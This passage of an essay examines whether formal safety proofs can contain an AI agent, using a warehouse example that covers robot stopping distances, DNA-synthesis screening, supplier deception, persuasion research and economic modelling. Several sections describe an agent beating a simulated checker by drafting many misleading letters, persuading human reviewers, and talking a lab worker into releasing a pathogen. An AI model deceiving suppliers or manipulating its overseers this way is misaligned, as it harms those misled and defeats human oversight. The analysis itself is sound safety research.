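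For example, suppose a piece of loose plastic film drifts through the warehouse, and the error in its predicted position doubles every second. If sensors locate the film to within a millimetre, the prediction stays accurate to within a metre for about 10 seconds. Locating it to within a thousandth of a millimetre extends that to about 20 seconds. To predict a minute ahead, the sensors would have to locate the film to within a thousandth of the width of a proton. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the error comes from measuring the film's starting position.

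The film can't leave a closed hall, however, so the error can't grow beyond the size of the hall. Knowing only that the film is somewhere in the hall doesn't help anyone find it, but it may be enough for the owner if every robot can drive over film safely.

Physical laws supply other bounds that hold for every path a chaotic system might take. If a bottle falls from a shelf five metres up, nobody can predict where it will bounce. Gravity gives it only a fixed amount of energy, though, so its speed can never exceed

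$$v = \sqrt{2gh} = \sqrt{2 \times 9.81 \times 5} \approx 9.9 \text{ metres per second}$$

This assumes that the bottle starts at rest and that nothing pushes it. If it falls as part of a 500-kilogram pallet, other objects can pass energy to it. Conservation of energy alone would allow a half-kilogram bottle to receive all the pallet's energy and fly off at 313 metres per second, nearly the speed of sound. That bound is true but rules out almost nothing, and tightening it requires a more detailed model of the collisions.

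Limits on speed are often more useful than limits on energy. Someone who walks at no more than 1.6 metres per second will be within 3.2 metres of their present position after two seconds, and that range grows by 1.6 metres each second instead of doubling.

Counting can replace simulation inside a cell too. Thornburg and colleagues predicted that the minimal cell takes up 15,000 glucose molecules per second. They calculated from the steps that break down glucose that the cell can make at most 45,000 molecules per second of ATP, which carries energy around the cell. This limit holds wherever the cell's thousands of other molecules are, provided the list of reactions that make ATP is complete. The researchers also mention a reaction outside these steps that makes a much smaller amount.

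### The dispute over DNA synthesis

Tegmark and Omohundro propose requiring safety proofs from DNA synthesis machines, which build DNA to order. This is a harder test of whether a bound can replace a prediction, because limits on energy are little help against a virus, which gets the energy to multiply from the cells it infects.

Dickson claims that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is similarly doubtful in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he says that the proof would need quantum chemistry and that nobody knows what much of human RNA is. A full simulation is out of reach. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and each would take far more computing than the minimal cell. Even if each took the same amount, a million copies of the Illinois team's computer would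 need about 590,000 years to simulate 105 minutes.

Even a perfect simulation would only prove what happens to that body in the simulated conditions. It would not cover people with different immune systems, and, as Dickson points out, someone could do harm by inserting a sequence directly into human cells with a gene-editing tool. His argument therefore shows that nobody can predict everything a sequence might do, but someone might still be able to prove that a sequence lacks something it needs to do one particular kind of harm.

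Ammann's test, which pairs each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, relies on this. A virus has to enter human cells to infect them, so proving that it can't enter also proves that it can't infect, without anyone having to predict symptoms. For each pair, she would simulate a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If a patch is 20 nanometres thick, it contains roughly 60 million atoms, fewer than the largest atomic simulations already handle. But those simulations cover short periods and use approximate forces, whereas a proof would have to cover every way the proteins could meet. Simulating one patch at the quantum level would take about 1,700 years on the chemist's hundreds of cores, at one day per cubic nanometre. Testing a virus with 10 proteins against 3,000 human surface proteins would require 30,000 patches.

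If the model of entry were sound, the test would prove that the virus, as designed, can't infect human cells by itself. It could miss the sugars that influenza viruses use, as well as viruses that later mutate and gain the ability to enter. It would also pass sequences that do harm without infecting people, such as a toxin gene that someone puts into bacteria or the genome of a virus that kills crops.

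Ammann proposes the test as part of a larger system. Laboratories would tag the DNA fragments that might help something enter human cells, develop antibodies against the resulting proteins, and refuse to make any fragment for which no antibody works. Hospitals would be able to produce the antibodies quickly, and a monitoring network would look for the tagged threats in the environment. The system would allow useful drugs that the test alone would reject, but safety would then depend on antibodies working and reaching patients in time, which a proof about membranes doesn't cover. Ammann accepts that the system is beyond current capabilities and expects AI to help build it.

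Under Omohundro's version, the machine would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Software can compare two strings of letters exactly, so engineers could already prove that the machine makes nothing off the list. That proof would not show that everything on the list is safe, alone or in combination. If the board approved every possible piece ten letters long, for example, the list would have only about a million entries, but someone could join those pieces into any genome. Approving only long, well-studied sequences would mean that researchers had to wait for the board whenever they designed a new one.

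One reader replied to Dickson by defending an even narrower proposal, a machine that provably can't make certain named pathogens. Such a machine would inconvenience researchers less, but a list of forbidden sequences can miss a dangerous variant that differs from a listed one by a few letters.

Dickson also objects that, for all these machines, a buyer who checks the proof still has to know that it describes the machine on the bench, with no hidden access and no faulty parts. Checking this might mean taking the machine apart. Omohundro would design the hardware to resist tampering, which leaves an engineering assumption that people can at least test. Omohundro's proposal is the only one that people could build with present knowledge, because it leaves the biological judgement to the board. Ammann's would be more useful if it worked, since it could assess a sequence that no board had seen,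 but it depends on a model of cell entry that nobody has shown to be sound.

### What can be proven about the warehouse robots

The one-metre bound is much easier than either, because it concerns distances and speeds. With the earlier figures, a robot must start to react when a walking person is 4.3 metres away so that it never moves within a metre of them. The owner has to establish the several parts of this claim in different ways.

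| Part of the claim | How the owner can establish it |
|---|---|
| If every figure is right, the robot stops in time | Proof from the laws of motion |
| The software orders the brakes on whenever the reported distance is 4.3 metres or less | Software proof |
| The robot reacts within 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared or more | Tests on the worst floor, and regular servicing |
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second | Site rules, fences, or a higher figure in the model |
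| The sensors report everyone within 4.3 metres | Tests, and a layout without blind spots |

Only the first two parts are theorems, and they apply only when the other three hold. Similarly, the ACAS X theorem covers only pilots who respond as it assumes. The owner can make the other parts safer by choosing more cautious figures. If the owner assumes that people might run at 4 metres per second, for example, the robot has to react at 7.2 metres instead of 4.3.

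Blind corners need a separate speed limit. If someone can step out from behind a shelf two metres away, a robot at full speed can't stop in time, however good its sensors are. With the original walking speed and brakes, it would have to pass such corners at about 0.59 metres per second or less to stay within the bound. Once the owner has marked the corners on a map, a verifier can prove that the software never commands a higher speed there.

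*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and factories, and concludes that small, stable requirements such as speed limits and permitted zones are easier to specify and enforce than the intent of a new instruction. In one study it describes, a server checked every command to a drone against the boundary of the drone's permitted zone. Over 110 simulated trials that tried to make the drone leave the zone, the AI model declined 48 commands, the server blocked the other 62, and the drone never left.

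Specifications for whole tasks are much less reliable. On Planetarium, a benchmark in which a model translates plain-language instructions into a formal planning language, a planner could solve 94.4% of GPT-4o's translations, but only 24.8% of the translations meant the same as the instructions. Newer models may do better, but the gap shows that a successful plan is weak evidence that the robot is doing the right task. People can also choose the wrong property to check. In a test of programs for industrial controllers, the computers that run factory equipment, sabotaged programs that never finish would have satisfied the obvious safety property for a valve.

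A program can also pass its checks and then fail on the machine. One system wrote robot programs that solved ten tasks in simulated copies of real scenes, and eight of the ten also succeeded on the real robot. With so few tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Another system's programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. In a study of robotic endoscopy, replayed data seemed to support a controller, but all 16 of its physical attempts failed and ended in an emergency stop. These studies used simulation or replay rather than proofs, but a proof based on the same model of the robot would inherit the model's errors.

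Completing a task is weak evidence that a robot is safe. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark of tabletop robots in which control systems that completed more than 90% of their tasks still broke a safety rule in 18–28% of runs. A warehouse robot could deliver every pallet on time while repeatedly passing too close to people.

Li and colleagues found no study measuring how many of the program changes accepted by an AI agent's full cycle of writing and testing later fail an independent check. A useful trial of the one-metre bound would put robots with proven controllers on a real floor, move dummies into their path from behind shelves, and record which assumption failed whenever a robot came too close.

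## How far people and social situations can be modelled

The owner's second bound, that the agent may not deceive suppliers, poses two separate problems. The modellers have to predict what a supplier will believe and do after reading a letter, and they have to define "deceive" exactly enough for a verifier to check. Suppose the agent writes, "We have another offer at 40 euros a unit," and the offer is real but for thinner cardboard. Even if the modellers could predict perfectly that the supplier will drop its price to 39 euros, they would still need a definition to decide whether the letter was deceptive. That definition, however exact, wouldn't tell them how the supplier will interpret the letter.

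Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a world model used to veto harmful actions has to include people's social and mental worlds, because the unforeseen consequences of AI affect society as much as physical objects. He also thinks theories of society are much weaker than theories of nature. Physicists can say fairly precisely where Newton's mechanics stops working, while the limits of a social theory are vague. A successful physical theory explains a large amount of data with a few assumptions, and social theories rarely face so strict a test. He suspects that even a good theory of human behaviour would probably imply that people are unpredictable. His partial remedy is a model that allows for a broad range of outcomes and therefore blocks more actions. This is sound over-approximation applied to people, and it helps only if the range is still narrow enough to rule some outcomes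 out.

### Averages and individual replies

For large groups the range can be narrow. Suppose the agent sends the same request for a discount to n suppliers, each of whom independently agrees with probability p. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the share who agree differs from p by t or more:

$$P\big(|\text{share} - p| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

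With 1,000 suppliers and a margin of five percentage points, the limit is about 1.3%. The modeller needs to estimate p from similar letters, but doesn't need a theory of why suppliers agree. With a single supplier, the share can only be 0 or 1, and the inequality gives no useful limit.

The suppliers' independence matters as much as their number. If the 1,000 suppliers belong to ten trade associations and every member follows its association's advice, there are only ten independent decisions. The formula then gives a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out. Ammann accepts a restriction of this kind and considers guaranteed safe AI less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers averages out their differences.

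Averages can't show that an agent stays within the deception bound, because misleading even one supplier in a thousand would break it. The one-metre bound also concerns individuals, but the model can rely on a maximum walking speed, while there is no comparable limit on how much one sentence can change a person's beliefs.

### Simulated people

Researchers have tried to predict individuals by having language models imitate them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave each transcript, averaging about 6,500 words, to a language model and told it to answer as the interviewee would.

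The people and their simulations answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The simulations gave the same answer as the person 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. When the people answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time. The paper's headline accuracy of 85% is 69% divided by 81%. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political views scored 71% on that scale, so the interviews helped considerably.

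The simulations were less accurate in games played for money, such as dividing a sum with a stranger. Of these tests, the games are the closest to haggling with a supplier. Predictions correlated at 0.66 with what people did, and the interviews did not significantly reduce the average error.

Park and colleagues also ran five experiments from social science on both the people and their simulations. The same four findings were reproduced in both, but in three of the four the effect was between three and nine times as large among the simulations, by the usual measure. That measure divides the difference between two experimental groups by the spread of answers within them, so the simulated people may have been too alike. This matters for a safety bound, which depends on the size of an effect as well as its direction.

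Later work has been cautious about using such simulations as evidence. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) treats their validation, and whether their results carry over to the real world, as a major open question. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) notes that earlier simulations mainly covered areas with observable outcomes, quick feedback or clear objectives, so it was unclear whether simulated people would reproduce known patterns in the public's attitudes and behaviour around security and privacy. A supplier deciding whether to open the agent's attachment is making a security decision of this kind.

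### Why high accuracy is not a sound bound

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right, but a sound model has to allow for every answer a person might give. A simulation with 69% accuracy rules out the true answer nearly a third of the time. Even a perfect record of what people said two weeks earlier would get 19% of their answers wrong. A modeller could make the predictions sound by allowing several answers to each question, but the survey questions had only 3.7 options on average, so allowing two or three would often rule out very little.

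The 85% figure is also an average, and scores varied between people, with a standard deviation of 11 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one simulated person in six scored below 74%, and the owner wouldn't know in advance which simulated suppliers would score that low.

Errors in a simulation become more dangerous when an agent optimises against it. Suppose a simulated supplier recognises 99% of misleading letters, and the agent may send any letter that the simulation passes. An agent looking for a discount might draft 200 misleading versions. If the simulation's errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one version gets through. The owner needs to know how reliable the simulation is on the letters the agent would select, and the 99% figure only measures its reliability on misleading letters in general.

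### Letters from a very persuasive writer

Data on how people respond to other people may also understate what an AI can do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

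| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the topics. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

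The highest estimate for any human persuader in the first two experiments was a shift of 9.9 points, while the AI systems averaged 13.9. A model that took the best human persuader as the upper limit would therefore have been unsound. Individual reactions were hard to predict even when the average was well established. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal they discussed with an AI, 48% ended up supporting it.

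The results also suggest that an owner can't rely on suppliers to notice deception. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

Suppliers may be harder to persuade than these participants, who were paid volunteers with little at stake and typically talked for 14 minutes. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But a supplier who signs a contract the same afternoon has to honour it even if the effect later fades.

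### People who learn about the model

People, unlike forklifts, can change their behaviour once they know how a system works. Suppose past quotes from suppliers range from 38 to 44 euros and average 41, and the agent accepts any quote up to 44. Once the suppliers work out this rule, they may all quote 44. Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique. The forecast of 41 is then wrong, but the agent still never pays more than 44, because its own rule enforces that limit. A bound that depends only on the agent's own conduct therefore still holds after people learn about it, which may not be true of one that depends on other people's habits.

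Hackenburg and colleagues let the coached debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. The debaters then wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, so a model of their writing based on the first experiment would have been wrong for the second. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance, so a forecast of their average effect would have been much more accurate.

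### Terms that rules leave open

Even with perfect predictions, the owner would still have to decide what counts as deception. Suppose the agent writes that it can't pay more than 42 euros when the owner would pay 45. Some people would call this a lie, and others would call it a bluff that every negotiator expects.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this difficulty in his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to a car, but may or may not apply to a child's electric toy car. Hart called this open texture and gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Until the toy car turns up, nobody has weighed the child's enjoyment against other visitors' peace and quiet. Hart thought that rules could settle everything in advance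 only in a world with a limited number of features, all of them known. The warehouse and its suppliers don't meet that condition, even though a formal model of them does.

More data about suppliers would reduce the first problem but not the second. If an owner hasn't decided whether a bluff is deception, there is no definition to formalise. Writing the specification may force the decision, as it did with the one-metre bound, but new cases will keep arising.

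Work on turning statutes into code shows how far careful formalisation can go. In 2021 Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala, a programming language for law. Lawyers and programmers go through a statute together and write code beside each passage. They can state a general rule and then its exceptions, as statutes usually do. When the researchers formalised French family benefits in Catala, they found an error in the government's program.

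They also formalised a section of American tax law that exempts up to $250,000 of profit on the sale of a home. Roughly, the seller must have owned the home, and used it as a principal residence, for at least two of the previous five years. A program can add up the periods and calculate the exemption, but somebody has to enter when the home was the seller's principal residence. If the seller has two homes, which one counts can depend on where they work, vote and receive post. The researchers chose laws that already describe a calculation, and they acknowledged that other areas of law leave much more to interpretation.

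The terms an owner might use in a bound divide in a similar way.

| Term | What a program can check | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | Every figure in the letter matches company records | Whether the letter as a whole gives a false impression |
| Consent | An authorised person signed the contract | Whether that person understood it and felt free to refuse |
| Harm | The supplier received full payment on time | Whether the terms left the supplier unfairly worse off |

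A human reviewer could supply the judgements for each letter, and the verifier could take them as inputs. The guarantee would then depend on the reviewer, whom the agent might also persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this risk for people who audit AI systems.

### Limiting what the agent can send

Dalrymple hopes to avoid defining such terms by limiting something simpler (his hypothesis of deontic sufficiency), much as a cap of 80 decibels protects a listener's hearing. The cap works because people can measure how loud a sound is and know roughly what level damages hearing. But it doesn't prevent other harms, such as a lie told quietly. Dalrymple was thinking of limits that would hold for a few weeks until a better solution arrived, and *Safety first*, a short collection of passages about the idea, includes a warning that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

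The nearest equivalents of loudness in the agent's letters are their length and frequency, and the persuasion experiments tested a cap on both. The researchers limited an AI to messages of about 55 words instead of 294 and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one, as long as the debaters typically took. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. The cap reduced persuasion without any model of the reader's mind. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, and the experiment did not identify a safe level comparable to 80 decibels. The agent's sentence about another offer has only nine words, so no practical limit on length would exclude it.

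A stricter cap limits how much the agent can choose. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that a proposed solution is both correct and the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. For the warehouse, company records and a fixed rule could determine every order letter, so the agent couldn't choose words to suit a particular reader. The owner might relax this and let the agent pick a quantity from 1 to 500 and one of eight delivery dates. That allows 4,000 possible letters, or about 12 bits, and people could review them all in advance. If the agent could freely write a 50-word letter from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there would be 10¹⁵⁰ possible versions, although most would be nonsense.

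This seems the most promising treatment of the letters, because it limits how precisely the agent can manipulate anyone and needs no psychology. It still doesn't prove that no supplier forms a false belief. Even if every letter were accurate, the agent could order 500 units every week for two months, leading the supplier to hire staff for future orders, and then stop. The owner would also lose the benefit of an agent that can negotiate.

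### Boundaries between systems

Dalrymple has also proposed a more general specification that avoids most of human ethics by forbidding an AI to violate the boundaries of people and other living systems. Posting as davidad in 2022, he said that much of his optimism about deontic sufficiency came from recent work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on formalising boundaries. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* ("MVP" stands for minimum viable product) collects his statements on the subject, and he endorsed it as a fine picture of his best hope at the time. In one statement he imagines a "night watchman", an AI that gives its citizens only basic security. It would judge the world by its worst-off citizen, counting boundary violations and any lack of basic natural resources. It would prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, which develops inside a person's boundary.

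Critch's definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* divides the world into four parts. A living system has an inside, V, and a boundary with two parts: a passive part, P, through which the world affects the system, and an active part, A, through which the system affects the world. Everything else is the environment, E. For a supplier, V could be what its staff know and what its internal records contain, P the messages the staff read, and A their replies and deliveries. The boundary is intact if the environment influences the inside only through P. Critch measures any other inward influence as infiltration:

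$$\text{Infil} = \operatorname{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \,\big|\, V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

Here I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the environment would improve a prediction of the system's next state for someone who already knew V, A and P. Agg combines the values over time, for example by taking their average or maximum. A similar formula measures exfiltration, outward influence that bypasses A.

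The definition uses only information and causation, with no list of human values, and Critch thinks very different parties could agree on it for this reason. He also suspects that norms of respecting boundaries tend to emerge wherever living systems interact, though he calls this speculation.

The measure identifies some of the ways an agent could wrong a supplier. If a robot crushed a visiting driver, or a program hidden in an attachment altered the supplier's price list, the environment would have changed V without going through anything the staff had read. But a lie goes through P like any other message. Suppose the supplier reads that another firm has offered 40 euros, when no such offer exists. If we already know what the supplier has read and believes, knowing that the offer is false doesn't help us predict its next decision. Infiltration is therefore zero, as it would be if the offer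 were real.

Critch also considers boundary crossings that aren't violations. In his example, two single-celled organisms open their boundaries to exchange DNA, which isn't a violation as long as each opens up according to its own decision rule. But a supplier who cuts its price after reading a false offer is also following its own decision rule, so this test wouldn't count the deception as a violation. The test could also require that the supplier would be willing to make the same choice if it knew the truth. That is closer to consent, but a verifier could check it only with a model of how the supplier thinks, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

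The answer also depends on where the modeller draws the boundary. If P includes everything that reaches the supplier's mail server, the hidden program also arrives through P and no longer counts as infiltration. Critch calculates the measure from a probability distribution over possible histories, so an attack with zero probability under that distribution adds nothing to the total.

An AI could cause a catastrophe through persuasion, for example by talking a laboratory worker into releasing a pathogen. Persuasion therefore matters even if, as Dalrymple could fairly reply, his aim is to prevent human extinction rather than dishonest business deals. The release would violate many people's boundaries, but the verifier would detect this danger only if the model allowed for what the worker might do after reading the AI's message. A sound model could assume that readers might do anything they are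 physically able to do, as the one-metre bound does for pedestrians. That might be tolerable for messages to a cardboard supplier, but the verifier would have to reject every message, however innocent, to someone with access to dangerous pathogens, unless locks and other people's checks made a release impossible.

Ammann leaves out chatbots because formally specifying safety in a domain as open as natural language seems intractable to her. Yet some of the AI systems she wants to contain may be able to exploit human psychology. One critic asked how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and how much economically valuable work would remain if such systems were instead limited to formally verifiable tasks.

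## What it would take to formalise an economy

The owner's third bound forbids any purchase that moves a market price by more than 1%, so verifying compliance means formalising at least part of an economy. Formalising an economy can mean computing a good allocation (who should make what and who should get it), forecasting what will happen, or bounding what a single participant can cause. A containment guarantee requires only the third.

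| Task | Question for the warehouse | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate | Which goods should go on which shelves and lorries? | The owner's aims, the stock and the available space |
| Forecast | What will cardboard cost in March? | A pattern that continues to hold |
| Bound | How far can one order move the price of cardboard? | A limit on how other traders can respond |

Success at one task doesn't ensure success at the others. Grid operators in much of the United States allocate electricity well by solving an optimisation problem every few minutes to find the cheapest mix of power stations whose output the lines can carry. But in 2000, when California's operator paid companies to relieve crowded lines, Enron's traders collected payments by scheduling power in a loop that relieved nothing, as the company's lawyers explained in a memo that December. The operator's software calculated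 a schedule from the data it received, but didn't limit what a trader could gain by choosing that data.

A good forecast doesn't necessarily provide a bound either. If the price of cardboard has risen 3% every autumn for ten years, someone could predict next autumn's price from the calendar alone. But that forecast has no term for the agent's orders, so the owner can't use it to predict how a larger order would affect the price.

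A bound can also exist where forecasting is impractical, as with the drifting plastic film that can't leave the hall. *models of society are built on models of agents* gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to simple rules about their neighbours. In general, nobody can predict a pattern's future without running it step by step, but it may still be possible to bound its population. Live cells spread by at most one cell per step in each direction, so a pattern that starts inside a 10-by-10 square never has more than 44,100 live cells in its first 100 steps.

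### The socialist calculation debate

Economists have argued for a century about whether planners could compute how to allocate an economy's resources. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan rationally. If the state owned all the land, machines and materials, he argued, nobody would trade them, so they would have no market prices. Planners could count the tonnes of steel a railway needed, but they couldn't tell whether the railway was worth more than the other things they could make with the steel.

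Oskar Lange replied in 1936–37 that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. It would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus. Managers of state firms would take these prices as given, choose the cheapest method of production, and expand output until the last unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board wouldn't have to solve any equations, because it would adjust prices the way Lange thought markets already did.

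Simon and Saari (1978) note in *Effective Price Mechanisms* that this procedure can fail when there are more than two goods. Changing each good's price in proportion to the good's shortage does not always lead to an equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good. Some rules do converge, but they use information about how demand for each good responds to the price of every other, which for 1,000 goods is about a million numbers. Simon and Saari prove that no convergent rule can work with substantially less information.

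In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that planners' main difficulty was getting the knowledge they would need before they could calculate anything. Much of this knowledge is local and short-lived, such as that a lorry will return half empty on Thursday. Millions of people each hold a little of it, and prices let them act on what others know. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise without needing to know why. Leonid Hurwicz, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter later formalised this idea mathematically. They showed that, in a standard class of economies, prices let people confirm that an allocation is efficient while exchanging fewer numbers than any other well-behaved mechanism would need.

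Hayek's argument implies that a market can allocate goods well while giving its participants too little information to bound their own effects. The warehouse agent can buy sensibly if it knows only that cardboard costs 50 euros. To work out how far its order will move the price, it would need to know how much everyone else would buy or sell at 50.10 euros, 50.20 euros and so on. The price does not include that information.

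### How much computing a plan needs

Lange wrote in the 1960s that computers had made his trial-and-error procedure obsolete, since a machine could solve the equations in under a second. Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, later argued in detail that modern computers had made central planning feasible.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated what such a plan would cost to compute. He took the linear version of the problem, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had pioneered:

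$$\max_y \; v \cdot y \quad \text{subject to} \quad C y \le x$$

Here y lists how much to make of each product, v gives the value of a unit of each, x lists the available resources, and C records how much of each resource every product uses. For n products and m constraints, the best guarantee he cites puts the number of steps in proportion to

$$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the error that the planners will accept. If m grows along with n, the effort grows as the 3.5th power of the problem's size. A problem a thousand times larger therefore takes about 30 billion times the work.

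The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Commercial software could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes in 2012, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With only 1,000 locations, there are 12 billion variables, and computing one plan would take roughly 1,000 years even on Shalizi's assumption.

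Accepting an approximate plan hardly helps, because the amount of work depends on the tolerated error, ε, only through a logarithm. Tolerating an error of 1% instead of one in a million reduces the work only by a factor of three. With any known method, computing only the best prices and leaving firms to respond to them is as hard as computing the whole plan.

These figures come from a guarantee that covers even the hardest linear problems, and both theory and practice have improved on it. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved a guarantee with an exponent of about 2.37, which would cut the factor of 30 billion to about 13 million, though their algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest. In practice, the mathematician Martin Grötschel observed that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Shalizi's thousand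 years is therefore a poor prediction of how long future computers will need, but his point that the work grows much faster than the problem still holds for these guarantees.

Cockshott's reply relies on sparsity, meaning that most products use only a few of the economy's millions of inputs. If each uses k on average, his method takes time proportional to kn log(1/ε), so a problem a thousand times larger takes only a thousand times as long. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi accepts this result but says that the method solves an easier problem than the planner's. The method starts with a complete list of what to produce and one fixed recipe for each product, then adds up the inputs. For example, if a box takes half a kilogram of paper and two minutes of machine time, 1,000 boxes take 500 kilograms and about 33 hours. A planner also has to choose between alternatives,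 such as cardboard boxes and plastic crates. That choice depends on the relative values of paper and plastic, which depend on all their other uses.

Shalizi adds that some later papers by Cockshott state the full optimisation problem but don't examine how much harder it is. He also considers dividing the economy into nearly independent parts and planning each separately. This would save a lot of work, but finding a good division is itself hard, and the parts would still compete for labour. If the planners ignored such connections, each part would behave rather like a firm, and the parts would need something like a market to coordinate them.

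Other difficulties would remain even with faster computers. Fixed costs break the linear model, since a flight needs a crew and fuel whether it carries one passenger or 200. No efficient general method exists for solving such problems. Factory managers may lie about what they can produce. Somebody also has to choose v, the relative value of every product in every place, and people disagree about that.

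Shalizi accepts that planning works when planners have good data, a clear objective and a problem of limited size. A single warehouse meets these conditions, so an agent could plausibly plan its shelves and lorries almost perfectly. The computation needed to plan a whole economy does not rule out forecasting or checking bounds, because neither requires finding the best plan. For example, a verifier can check that an order contains no more than 500 units without working out whether 500 is the right number.

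### Would AI answer Hayek?

AI could change the argument about knowledge more than faster computers did. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* defends Hayek with the example of a bank manager who takes in many cues at once and couldn't list them if a planner asked. It also considers the reply that a model could learn to detect the same patterns from video, audio and biometric data. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that instruction could not replace, but self-driving cars now perform well.

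Self-driving cars show that a machine can learn a skill its teachers can't put into words. They are weaker evidence about planning, because some of the facts a planner needs don't exist until people make choices. A supplier may not know how it would replace cardboard at 60 euros until the price reaches 60 and its engineers start looking. Hayek developed this point in a 1968 lecture on competition as a way of discovering facts. An AI planner could run more experiments and question more people than any ministry, so it might reduce the problem considerably, but it would still have to wait for people to respond.

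Verification also needs a model that people can audit, so a neural network that learned everything the bank manager knows might improve allocation without making the economy easier to formalise.

### What individual behaviour implies about a market

The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, proved in the early 1970s, limits what a modeller who can't observe everyone can derive about the behaviour of the market as a whole from general assumptions about individuals.

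The theorem concerns an economy where people trade goods they already own and take prices as given. For any list of prices p, each person has an excess demand for every good, which is the amount they want minus the amount they own. Adding these up gives the market's excess demand z(p), and an equilibrium is a p for which z(p) = 0. Since everyone spends exactly what their goods are worth, z must satisfy Walras' law:

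$$p \cdot z(p) = 0$$

Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price leaves z unchanged. Toda and Walsh (2024), in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium*, explain how little else must be true of z. Gérard Debreu's version of the result applies to any continuous function that obeys Walras' law and any minimum price above zero. Some group of people with ordinary preferences will have exactly that function as their market excess demand whenever every price is at or above the minimum. The group needs no more people than there are goods.

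Even a simple economy of this kind can have several equilibria. In an example from Toda and Walsh, two people own equal amounts of two goods, say cardboard and tape. One puts a weight of 10% on cardboard and 90% on tape, and the other does the reverse. If the benefit of each good grows as the logarithm of the amount consumed, the market clears only when the two goods have the same price. If the benefit follows a quadratic curve instead, there are three equilibria, in which tape costs about 0.31, 1 and 3.25 times as much as cardboard. The theory doesn't determine which of these will occur.

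The theorem also affects the bound on price. Suppose the agent buys q extra units of cardboard while all other prices stay fixed. The new price p′ must satisfy z(p′) + q = 0, where z now refers to cardboard alone. If excess demand falls as the price rises, then for a small order

$$p' - p \approx \frac{q}{|z'(p)|}$$

so λ, the price rise per unit bought, is 1 divided by the slope of excess demand. The earlier figure of a tenth of a cent means that a price rise of one euro reduces everyone else's excess demand by 1,000 units. But the theorem allows the slope to take any value, including values close to zero, where a small order moves the price enormously. The general assumptions alone therefore can't provide a limit on λ.

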